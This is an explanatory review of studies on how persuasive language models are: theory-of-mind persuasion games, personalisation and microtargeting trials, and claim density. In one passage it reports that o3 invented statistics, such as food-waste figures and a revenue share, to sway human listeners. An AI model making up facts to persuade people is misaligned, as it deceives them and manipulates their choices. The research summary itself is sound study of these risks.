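One of the people who won a hidden game about education policy started by asking the bot which option it was choosing and what it liked and disliked. The bot disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness. The persuader first said that A would raise student achievement, which was a point against A for this bot, but then added that A would reduce competitiveness and C would increase it. The bot switched to A.

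Few real people object to student achievement, or to safety, progress and public trust all at once, so o3's opening message would be a fair guess in an ordinary conversation. MindGames penalises such guesses because its listeners can have any combination of likes and dislikes. That makes it a good test of whether a persuader asks what the listener thinks, but it will overstate how often a persuader who doesn't ask goes wrong with real people.

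### The earlier study of o1-preview

The human results come from the team's 2025 study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, which also tested o1-preview in the same game. It won 78% of revealed games. In the hidden condition, its success rate was 11 percentage points below people's and not significantly above the 10% baseline. The later model, o3, did no better in either condition.

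In the 2025 study's hidden games, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, who mostly began with questions. In about an eighth of these games, it disclosed so much that it could no longer win, which almost never happened when it could see the listener's preferences. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

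A persuader needs to know everything the listener knows and values to be sure of winning a hidden game. People asked about all of it in roughly 40% of games, while none of the five models did so in more than 23%.

Using the answers takes a separate skill. GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 won no more than 20% of games even in the revealed condition. DeepSeek-R1, which, like o1-preview, reasons at length before responding, won around 70%.

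The researchers tried four changes to the hidden game, with 20 games for each. Showing o1-preview a successful game raised its success rate to 60%. Making it choose from a fixed menu whether to ask or disclose raised the rate to 80%, about the same as in the revealed condition. With a written hint that it might ask about the listener's preferences, it asked more but did not succeed more often. In the last version, the persuader had to get an automated screening system to approve experiments with rare metals, and the instructions avoided words such as "think" and "believe".

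GPT-4o and the Llama models also asked more questions in these versions, in some cases in every game, but won no more often. Asking Dilip about his evenings doesn't help a persuader who then talks about heart disease anyway. For o1-preview, though, the menu nearly closed the gap. It could ask questions and use the answers, but it seldom did both unless the format of the game pushed it to. The menu may also have reduced the planning it had to do, by narrowing an open conversation to a short list of moves.

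### Associative and causal theory of mind

Moore and colleagues explain the results of Experiment 1 by distinguishing two ways of understanding other people. An associative theory of mind connects observable things, such as where people last saw an object and where they look for it. That is enough to predict where Sally will look for her marble. A causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of what people do. Sally goes to the basket because she wants the marble and thinks it is there, so someone who wants her to go to the box can tell her that the marble has moved there.

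Planning theory of mind depends on causal theory of mind, and the researchers suggest that o3 has only the associative kind. In a revealed game, o3 is given a list of what the listener likes and can match it against a list of effects. In a hidden game it doesn't get that list, and it starts arguing without first finding out what the listener likes.

People's questions fit this account fairly well. People made nearly twice as many appeals in the hidden games, where they needed the answers, as in the revealed ones. o3 made less than 50% more appeals in the hidden games than in the revealed ones.

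The researchers' stronger claim, that o3 "is not particularly sensitive to what it knows about the target", is harder to accept. Its success rate rose from 6% to 65% when it had the information, so its choice of facts was highly sensitive to what it knew, even if the number of facts was not. A revealed game also involves more than matching. The persuader has to leave out true and attractive facts about a rival proposal, so it must predict what the listener would choose after hearing them. o3 could do this by calculation, without anything like a human understanding of minds, but it would still be predicting the effect of new information.

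Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested for a causal theory more directly. They reasoned that someone who understands how beliefs and desires lead to actions should be able to apply that understanding anywhere. In one set of problems, a character chose between a box close by and a basket about 50 steps away, each containing apples, oranges or both. In the other set, a character chose between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90, each an action film, a romance or a mixture. Every fruit problem had an exact counterpart about films, with waiting time replacing distance.

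GPT-4o looked competent in each setting. Its predictions agreed better with a formal model that combined the character's beliefs, desires and costs than with simpler models that left some of these out. But its predictions about fruit correlated only moderately with its predictions about films (r = 0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Muchovej and colleagues also gave it a character's action and asked what the character must have believed or wanted. Its answers about beliefs correlated strongly between the settings (r = 0.78), but its answers about desires correlated only weakly (r = 0.18).

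A poor grasp of people's desires would be a serious weakness in a persuader. The result is not decisive, because people may also treat a long wait and a long walk differently, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model that does not reason at length. Still, it shows why good predictions in one familiar setting are weak evidence of general understanding.

### Other explanations for o3's failure

Moore and colleagues accept that their results don't identify a single mechanism. The hidden condition tests several things at once, and o3 could have failed for reasons that have little to do with theory of mind.

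o1-preview may be poor at planning over several steps. A revealed game needs one good message, while a hidden game needs a series of questions, each depending on the last answer, before the persuader says anything substantial. The version with the screening system kept the hidden information but removed the talk of minds. o1-preview asked about everything more often in that version, as it would if minds were a particular problem for it. However, the sample game and the menu increased its questions by more, and both still involved another player. With so few games, neither explanation is clearly better supported.

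Memory is a less likely cause, because all the information o3 needed to track was in the text it received. A persuader may have to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information, which is a lot for a person, so memory limits might explain why people did so badly in the revealed condition. o3 may also lose track of who knows what, even if it remembers the facts themselves.

The bot is also less helpful than most human listeners because it doesn't volunteer its concerns. People tend to say what bothers them, and a model trained on human conversation may have come to rely on that. With human listeners, who did volunteer their concerns, o3 was at least as persuasive as people were. This could explain why o3 asked the bot too few questions, but it doesn't explain why, in the published dialogue, o3 argued against the answer it got.

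GPT-4o mislabelled some messages. One person checked 74 messages from all three MindGames experiments and agreed with GPT-4o on 89% of disclosures and 95% of appeals. Nearly all the errors were omissions. GPT-4o missed the disclosure in 8 of the 34 messages where the person saw one. Omissions matter because the bot receives only the facts that GPT-4o detects. But o3 won most of the revealed games, which used the same system, so labelling errors probably account for little of the gap.

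People also had some advantages over o3. They played 3.2 games each on average, and some started winning after their first, while o3 began every game with no memory of earlier ones. The sample game had helped o1-preview a lot, so o3 might well have improved with practice too. The researchers had also dropped games in which people rushed or wrote almost nothing. Even so, human performance was very uneven, with some participants winning every game and others none.

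### Newer models

o3 dates from April 2025, and the published MindGames results stop there. Later models have done well on a related task. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, turned the story about Sally and her marble around. Instead of answering questions about what Sally believes, a model had to bring the belief about, by sending characters in and out of rooms and moving objects while the right people were watching or absent. Some goals were nested, such as making one character wrong about what another believes.

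The researchers tested six models on 600 tasks and 40 people on 15 each. GPT-5 completed about 80% and was the only model to outperform people. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in just under half and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about a third. Both models and people succeeded more often at producing true beliefs than false ones, since producing a false belief usually requires keeping someone from seeing something.

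Each task also had a version in which the model only had to answer questions about a finished story. Gemini answered all the questions correctly in 84% of the false-belief tasks but could bring about the same beliefs in only 34%, so it could often understand a story without being able to plan one. GPT-5 had no such gap, scoring 77% on the questions and 80% on the actions. GPT-5's result is an advance in planning for what others will believe, and it weakens any claim that language models in general can't do this.

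Slater and colleagues, however, did not test whether a model would find out what a listener thinks. The model received its goals in full, and the characters went wherever it sent them and had no preferences to discover. In that respect the task resembles a revealed game. GPT-5's success rate varied by about 5 percentage points between settings such as a hotel, a hospital and a wedding reception, compared with about 1 point for people, although the tasks followed the same logic in each. The researchers suggest that models may be relying partly on associations between words.

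*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) raises a similar doubt about earlier tests in general, whose stories may be so familiar that models can pass by recognising the pattern. In its own test, models played an unfamiliar game with one another. They had trouble keeping track of what the other player knew and acting sensibly on the inferences they got right. A persuader in a hidden game has to do both, though people might be easier or harder to read than another model.

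Models can draw out hidden preferences when told to. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) paired four small models with a simulated user that, like the rational bot, answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The models had to ask one question per turn and then produce something that suited the user, such as a restaurant recommendation or a summary. Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and how many preferences the user had.

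How quickly a model learned a user's preferences depended largely on what it asked first. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, so it learned about the spicy food on its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, then regions of India, then dishes from the region the user had named, then festivals, and reached dietary restrictions only on its fifth. Each of Qwen's questions followed naturally from the previous answer, but they led away from what mattered to the user.

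These models asked because their instructions required it. *PrefDisco* (2025), which covers 21 larger models, also tells them to find out the user's preferences before answering. Neither benchmark involves persuasion, where a model can start arguing its own case immediately, as o3 did.

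## Does information about the listener make a model more persuasive?

o3 won far more games against the rational bot when it could see what the bot knew and valued. Information about human listeners has helped models much less, and in several trials researchers could not detect any benefit.

In most of these trials, researchers collect facts about each participant, give them to the model for only some participants, and compare how far the two groups come to agree with the model. The difference is the effect of personalisation, whether or not the model's arguments changed.

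### Small and null effects

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested GPT-4 on 8,587 Americans. The model wrote its messages in July 2023, so the trial is now mostly history, but its design is still useful. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, including their age, gender, religion, occupation and political party. A control group then read nothing, while everyone else read one message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. There were three kinds of message:

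- Generic: GPT-4 wrote the most persuasive message it could, knowing nothing about the reader.
- Targeted: GPT-4 received between one and nine facts about the reader. Its instructions were to choose arguments, tone and style to suit that person, without mentioning the facts.
- Mismatched: GPT-4 had the same instructions but received false facts, so it wrote for somebody else.

The table gives each message's effect in percentage points relative to the control group. The average gives more weight to issues with more precise estimates.

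| Issue | Generic | Targeted | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the targeted messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.226). On China and NATO, they did significantly worse. Each additional fact about the listener added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significant, and messages based on nine facts did no better than messages based on one.

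Whether a message fit its reader mattered a lot on NATO, where mismatched messages, written for somebody else, had almost no effect, but it made no difference on digital privacy. Averaged over the four issues, mismatched messages were about half as persuasive as generic ones, a significant difference, but they were not significantly less persuasive than correctly targeted ones. False information about the reader therefore made messages less persuasive, while true information brought no measurable benefit.

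In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested GPT-4 again, in May 2024. They ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom, with 1,819. The model tried to change the view each participant already held. Some participants read a generic message, and some read one customised to their background, including their age, religion, income, occupation and party. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly. The rest had a six-turn motivational interview, in which the model asked questions to help them find their own reasons for changing their minds and made no arguments.

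The customised message and the direct conversation had about the same effect as the generic message, which the researchers had expected to be the least persuasive. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The motivational interview, which they had expected to be the most persuasive, was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect on attitudes. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller gain from customising.

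Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarise the core argument of each message or conversation in one sentence, then compared the summaries using embeddings. Arguments for opposite positions were clearly different, but customised and generic arguments for the same position overlapped heavily. The researchers welcomed this overlap because it meant no group had simply received better arguments. Yet GPT-4 had been given each reader's job, religion and party for the customised messages, and it still made much the same case as it did without that information. It may have tailored the sub-arguments, which a one-sentence summary would not show.

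Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, so they could measure much smaller effects. They ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, covering 707 political issues. Participants had to exchange at least two turns with the model but typically stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. A conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

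The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- In the first study, they added to the model's prompt the participant's initial agreement score and written explanation of it.
- In the second, they fine-tuned models on successful conversations, about half of which came with that information plus nine further facts, such as age, ideology and party.
- In the second and third, a reward model chose the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. In half the conversations it could use the same personal information to choose.

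Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any study. The average conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of that. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in how much they shifted opinion.

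Poor data can't fully explain such a small gain, since participants had written down why they held their views. Owen would have told the model in writing that he worries about the climate, but he would probably have mentioned it in conversation too, and a model without his written explanation could then have used it. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing about listeners in advance, beyond what they reveal as they talk. The reward model could also choose only from the replies it was given. If all twelve replies to Dilip were about heart disease, knowing about his evenings would not have helped it.

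Hackenburg and colleagues also gave each model one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and shifted opinion by 8.34 points. Six others each described a strategy:

- presenting plenty of facts and evidence
- telling stories
- showing that other people agree
- borrowing techniques from parliamentary debates
- deep canvassing, which means drawing out the listener's views before arguing
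- moral reframing, which means connecting the position to the listener's core values

The last prompt described all of these and let the model choose. The information prompt did best, beating the basic prompt by 2.29 points, while the runner-up beat the basic prompt by 1.37. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic prompt, although they depend more on the listener than most of the other strategies.

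These results suggest that telling a model to pay attention to the listener does not reliably make it more persuasive. They don't show that an argument is less persuasive when it fits the listener's values. Many of the models had no advance information about those values, so a model told to appeal to them may have had to guess. Deep canvassing uses up turns on questions, and participants could leave after two turns. The models may also have carried out these strategies badly.

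Personalisation did no better in a live advertising campaign. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested advertisements that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote for newspaper articles. A selection ran for three days on Meta's platforms, aimed at women, men, young adults or older adults in the UK. Some advertisements changed only the tone. Others introduced a theme that the model associated with the target group, or emphasised the parts of the article that might appeal to that group. An advertisement for an article about hiking, for example, might stress endurance to men and scenery to women.

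None of these approaches significantly increased likes, comments, shares and saves compared with a generic advertisement, and some reduced them. However, Meta's software tends to show each advertisement to users who are predicted to respond, so the groups being compared were not truly random. The researchers therefore don't treat the results as estimates of how personalisation affects an individual. All the advertisements in the test also promoted the same article, and people can like a post without being persuaded by it.

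### Positive effects

Some early trials found a benefit. In four studies with 1,788 participants in total, messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than non-personalised ones (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*). People also found political advertisements more persuasive when they were matched to their personalities (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*). That is a weaker result than a change of opinion, because people may admire an argument without accepting its conclusion.

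*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured changes of opinion in 600 short debates involving 900 Americans. Each participant was randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

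Personalised GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 26.0% to 160.7%. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an 81.2% increase would turn even odds (a 50% probability) into odds of 1.812 to 1 (a 64.4% probability).

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with information to human debaters without it, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without personalisation. GPT-4 without information had odds 21.9% higher than those human debaters, although that difference was not significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the information itself raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. With 150 debates in each GPT-4 group, that gain was only just significant (p = 0.04). Human debaters did no better when they received the same information, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use it.

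Salvi and colleagues could not explain how the information had helped. On their measures of style, such as length, emotional tone and analytical language, GPT-4 wrote much the same way with the information as without it. They suspect GPT-4 raised different issues with different people, which would be tailoring, but they did not establish this.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured charitable donations. Participants saw short social media posts for six cancer charities and could keep a 10-cent bonus or share it among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three included a generic post, a post written for the participant's own group (one of 24, such as older, religious, right-leaning men), and a falsely personalised post written for people with roughly the opposite profile.

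In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalised posts did not raise significantly more in donations than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts did worst. In the second, with 642 participants, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalised ones. The gain from personalisation was statistically significant but was about a quarter of a cent per post. This time, falsely personalised posts did about as well as generic ones.

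These percentages combine the posts by people and by GPT-4.5. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts but different human ones. Students and graduates trained in behavioural science wrote the human posts for the first experiment. For the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize. The change of writers may therefore have contributed to the gain, although the researchers found no significant difference between the effects of personalisation on human and model posts.

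Participants also rated how persuasive each post was. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's generic and personalised posts scored almost the same, 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, while its falsely personalised posts scored 4.55. Falsely personalised posts were rated lower in both experiments, so the evidence that tailoring a post to the wrong person makes GPT-4.5 less persuasive is stronger than the evidence that accurate tailoring helps.

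*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) adjusted the complexity of the model's replies instead of its arguments. GPT-4o tried to correct people's misconceptions about investing, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts future returns. In the third study, it pitched its replies at, above or below participants' self-reported financial sophistication. When the level matched, belief in the misconception fell by 54 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It fell by 29 points less than that when the replies were too simple, but replies that were too advanced worked at least as well as matched ones.

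Talking down to people seems to have made the replies less persuasive, but the design makes it hard to be sure. GPT-4o had to pitch mismatched replies at least three levels away from the participant's own, so only fairly sophisticated people could receive replies pitched too low, and only fairly unsophisticated people could receive replies pitched too high. In the first study, people of below-average sophistication had changed their minds by about 23 points more than those above average, which could explain much of the pattern. The researchers also excluded 56% of the people in the matched group, compared with 20% of those who received simple replies. And since every participant received replies pitched at some chosen level, the study can't show whether matching is more persuasive than a good generic reply.

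Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, compared 36 ways of setting up Llama 2 to answer toxic Reddit comments. Some gave the model earlier messages from the conversation, ten of the user's previous posts, or a summary of the user's style and interests. Crowd workers rated some replies that drew on both the conversation and the user's history as more persuasive than generic replies. Several other kinds of added context made the replies worse.

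The crowd workers judged whether a reply seemed persuasive, but they were not the people it was meant to persuade. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies that a model had adapted to the hateful post sometimes made users more toxic, while generic warnings reduced the amount of hateful content they posted afterwards.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model is more persuasive when it has measurements of the listener's body. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and choose a suitable tone. Participants did not know about this until halfway through. Before they knew, they rated the model's persuasiveness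 at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Over all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position, on a seven-point scale, when it had the measurements.

When the model didn't have the measurements, it also wasn't told to infer the listener's state and adapt to it, so either the measurements or the instruction could have made the difference. In a preliminary test, four judges looked for signs that replies had adapted to the speaker's emotions. They found them in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both the measurements and an instruction to use them, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and 2.8% when it had only the measurements. The measurements therefore made almost no difference without the instruction. The instruction was about tone, and the study doesn't show that the model chose different arguments. The model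 asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, which may have made it sound more confident.

### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that models receive details such as age and party, which are only indirect clues to what someone cares about. In a letter responding to Hackenburg and Margetts, Teeny and Matz argued that simple demographics were bound to do worse than rich psychological data. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes, and that real campaigns can obtain this information.

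Better data about the listener hasn't always produced larger gains in persuasion. Salvi and colleagues found a sizeable gain using six demographic facts, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a tiny one using people's own explanations of their views. None of these trials compared the two kinds of data using the same model, so the value of better data is still uncertain.

The strength of the generic argument probably matters more. If most people who cut down on meat care about their health, a generic argument about health already suits most of them, so tailoring can add little. In Hackenburg and Margetts's trial, GPT-4 was told to choose its generic arguments strategically and had 200 words to make them, and these arguments shifted opinion by 6.2 points. Salvi and colleagues' debates compared personalisation with much weaker generic arguments. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at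 each stage, and when it had no information about participants, they tended to move away from its position, towards the side they had been told to argue.

The short debate turns may also have helped personalisation in another way. With 200 words, or seven turns of conversation, a model can mention health, animals, the climate and money, and Ruth will find something she cares about. With two sentences it has to choose, so knowing about the hens helps it more. This is only a conjecture, since no trial varied the length of both personalised and generic arguments.

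How much a model persuades people also depends on the topic. In Hackenburg and Margetts's trial, nothing the model wrote made people more favourable to renewable energy, probably because most of them already strongly supported it. Salvi and colleagues found that personalised GPT-4 had a clear advantage over human debaters on topics where opinions were weak or moderate, but no significant advantage where opinions were strong. Tailoring should help most when people have different reasons for resisting the same proposal, as Ruth, Owen and Dilip might, but the researchers chose their topics on other grounds, such as political importance or a balance of left and right.

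Finally, the trials measured different things. Several of the positive results are based on how persuasive people thought a message was, which can be misleading. When El Fraihi and colleagues surveyed people from the groups they had advertised to, older adults thought the version that would appeal to their peers was the one that had significantly reduced engagement in the live campaign. Wei and colleagues found a smaller effect on opinions than on ratings of persuasiveness.

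The studies also measure opinion on different scales, so an 81% rise in odds can look enormous beside 0.43 percentage points. When Salvi and colleagues repeated their analysis with ordinary averages, personalised GPT-4 beat human debaters by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That is 9% of the scale's length, and only part of it came from personalisation. The gain in that trial is still much larger than the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, but it is far less certain. When a small trial produces a barely significant result, the true effect is often smaller than the estimate.

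### Two explanations of a null result

Information about its readers did not make GPT-4 more persuasive. In the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, Hackenburg suggested that either microtargeting through text is a weak strategy or GPT-4 is bad at it.

The case for the first explanation is that people may not differ much in what persuades them. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research in which political messages moved people by similar amounts whatever their demographic traits. If that is generally true, the most persuasive argument for sanctions is the same for nearly everybody, and a model that replaces it with one tailored to a reader's age or religion will be less persuasive.

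Hackenburg and Margetts, however, describe a study by Tappin and colleagues in which microtargeting by demographic and political traits beat other strategies, though only on some issues. As Argyle and colleagues explain, Tappin and colleagues tested messages on people beforehand and used machine learning to find out which worked best for whom, whereas GPT-4 had to guess. Microtargeting through text may therefore work when a campaign has good evidence about its audience, and fail when a model relies on its own assumptions about what people with certain traits want to hear.

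That would support the second explanation, and Hackenburg and Margetts give reasons to think a model's guesses may be poor. Earlier research had found that language models often misjudge the opinions of demographic groups, even when told to answer as a member of the group. Post-training may also push a model towards the most common view within each group. It would then write to every Democrat as if they all thought alike, and some readers could find the result stereotyped or off-putting. This is another way a model could be bad at microtargeting, though Hackenburg and Margetts list it as a separate, third explanation. In their reply to Teeny and Matz, they also agreed that GPT-4 might not have personalised its messages enough.

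A simple calculation shows why the outcome of a trial can't decide between the two explanations. Suppose that information about listeners leads a model to a better argument for a proportion *q* of them, and that each of these listeners is persuaded by an extra *g* points. For everyone else the model's choice misfires, and its message is *c* points less persuasive than a generic one. The average gain from personalisation is then:

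$$G = qg - (1-q)c$$

A trial measures only *G*. *G* may be zero because well-chosen arguments are no more persuasive than generic ones, and *g* and *c* are both zero. But it can also be zero when tailoring is powerful and the model is bad at it. For example, if a well-chosen argument adds 6 points, a badly chosen one subtracts 2, and the model chooses well for a quarter of its listeners, the gains and losses cancel, since 0.25 × 6 = 0.75 × 2.

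Small gains are just as ambiguous. If misfires do no harm, a gain of 0.43 points could mean that the model always chooses well and each good choice adds 0.43 points, or that it chooses well one time in ten and each good choice adds 4.3. A larger trial would measure *G* more precisely, but it would not separate *q* from *g*.

GPT-4's targeted messages about China were 4.65 points less persuasive than its generic ones. The targeted messages may have relied on wrong assumptions about their readers, or the assumptions may have been right but the tailoring replaced a stronger argument that would have suited everyone.

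On NATO, correctly targeted messages beat mismatched ones by 4.66 points, so GPT-4 must have written differently for different readers, and the differences affected how persuasive the messages were. That counts against the idea that everyone responds alike, at least on that issue. But a mismatched message can do badly because it is plainly meant for someone else, and GPT-4 could avoid that mistake without understanding the reader well. The comparison therefore doesn't show how persuasive the right message would have been.

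None of the models named in these trials is more recent than spring 2025, and the two explanations imply different results for newer ones. If GPT-4 gained nothing because it was a poor judge of people, a more capable model could gain a good deal from the same ten facts. If instead most people find the same arguments convincing, a more capable model would mainly write better generic ones.

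## Why do untailored arguments still persuade people?

o3 won only 6% of its hidden games against the rational bot, which ignores everything except the facts that affect its score. People turned out to be easier to persuade. When Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with human listeners, o3 won about half of its hidden games, even though it asked those listeners almost nothing about themselves.

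### People in place of the bot

In Experiment 2, people replaced the bot as listeners. The researchers told each listener what to like and dislike, and paid them a dollar whenever they chose the best proposal by those standards. Human persuaders earned a dollar for each win.

In Experiment 3, listeners used their own values. They first answered a survey about whether they wanted each attribute to increase, decrease or stay the same, and the researchers looked for a game that matched their answers. A persuader could also win by changing what the listener cared about. In both experiments, participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or o3.

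| Experiment and condition | o3's wins | People's wins | o3's appeals per game | People's appeals per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, hidden | 51% of 43 games | 34% of 44 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2, revealed | 66% of 35 | 35% of 62 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 3, hidden | 43% of 23 | 37% of 57 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 3, revealed | 94% of 18 | 54% of 48 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

People and o3 both did far better than the 7.5% that random disclosures could achieve against the bot. o3's lead over people was statistically significant in the revealed games of both experiments, but not in the hidden ones.

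o3 had made 4.7 appeals per hidden game against the bot. With people it made about one every two games, and in Experiment 2 it asked more when it could already see the answers than when it couldn't. It went on stating facts at much the same rate as before, with 4.4 disclosures per hidden game in Experiment 2 and 5.1 in Experiment 3. Human persuaders made 1.9 and 2.6.

Part of the explanation is that people volunteer more about their preferences than the bot does. A listener who asks which option would do most for the environment has revealed a preference without being asked. The revealed games in Experiment 1 showed that o3 was good at choosing facts once it knew what a listener wanted. It was bad at finding that out, and a talkative listener makes that step unnecessary.

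### Replaying the conversations to the bot

That explanation seems incomplete, because the facts o3 chose for its human listeners would have persuaded the bot much less often. Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the facts in each transcript. In the hidden games of Experiment 2, o3 persuaded 51% of its human listeners but would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of the same games. The human persuaders' rate would have fallen from 34% to 2%. In the revealed games, o3's rate would have fallen from 66% to 17% and people's from 35% to zero. The gap was wider in Experiment 3, where o3 won 66% of its games across both conditions but would have won 12% against the bot.

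In a published game about school lunches, the listener favoured proposal A, which was good for both animal welfare and student choice, while o3 was arguing for proposal B. o3 replied that A's extra dishes would mean more preparation and 15–20% food waste, and that children who face too many options pick less healthy food. None of this was among the game's nine facts, and o3 had made up the figures. The bot would have ignored them, but the listener began to waver and eventually chose B.

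o3 used much the same argument on another listener in a revealed game about school lunches. It warned of long queues, wasted food and popular dishes running out, and it came back to these points in message after message. This listener kept replying that children should have a choice, and never gave in. Anyone who liked the longer menu might have heard the same reply, so it looks like a stock argument, although two dialogues can't show how often o3 argued this way.

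The human listeners were less gullible than the replay suggests. When two proposals tie, the bot keeps its original choice, whereas a person may let the persuader have their way because they lose nothing by it. Listeners in Experiment 2 almost never did worse than the bot. They made the same choice in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, and a better one, judged on all the facts, in 19%. Some proposals suited both players, so a listener could accept one because of a poor argument and lose nothing.

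### How far the two experiments can be trusted

Each condition in the table has 18 to 62 games because the researchers dropped every game in which the listener's first choice did not fit the assigned values or, in Experiment 3, the survey answers. That removed 182 games from Experiment 2 and 224 from Experiment 3. Of the 83 complete games in which o3 could see a listener's real preferences, only 18 remained, and o3 won 17.

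The rule is reasonable because a listener who starts from an unexpected position may already agree with the persuader. But it probably also kept the listeners whose choices were easiest to predict from a short survey, which would help a persuader who could see their answers.

Some results depend on the rule for dropping games. When the dropped games are included, o3's gain from seeing the listener's preferences in Experiment 3 is no longer significant (p = 0.13), but its lead over people in the hidden games becomes significant (p = 0.007). Its lead in the revealed games is significant under either rule, although under the stricter one it narrowly misses significance after a correction for the number of tests.

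Even with these doubts, a rise from 43% to 94% counts against the idea that o3 ignores the listener. In one of the revealed games it won, about ocean energy, the listener said that the health of the oceans mattered most. o3 answered that this made proposal B the right choice, and it focused its next two messages on reefs, kelp and fish. In a hidden game on the same subject, o3 told another listener about the same slow turbines and reef-like foundations, and even the same invented 2% share of revenue. That money went to restoring coral in one game and to town budgets in the other. A persuader can use stock material and still choose which parts to stress based on the listener.

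### The number of claims

Moore and colleagues suggest that people tolerated the sheer volume of information and may even have been persuaded by it. Larger studies have measured this volume as claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned eight prompts and compared how many claims each produced with how far it shifted opinion. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The prompt that asked for facts and evidence led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other prompts. Across all conditions in the three studies, claim density explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

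This is good evidence that prompts that produce more claims also produce more persuasive replies. It is weaker evidence that the claims cause the persuasion, because a prompt that asks for evidence will also change other things about a reply.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that limited how much the AI could write. Current models and several kinds of human persuader tried to change people's minds about UK policies. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. The models still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Then 43 of the debaters had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said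 at any point in their past conversations. The coaching cut the AI's lead to 4.1 points.

Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37.

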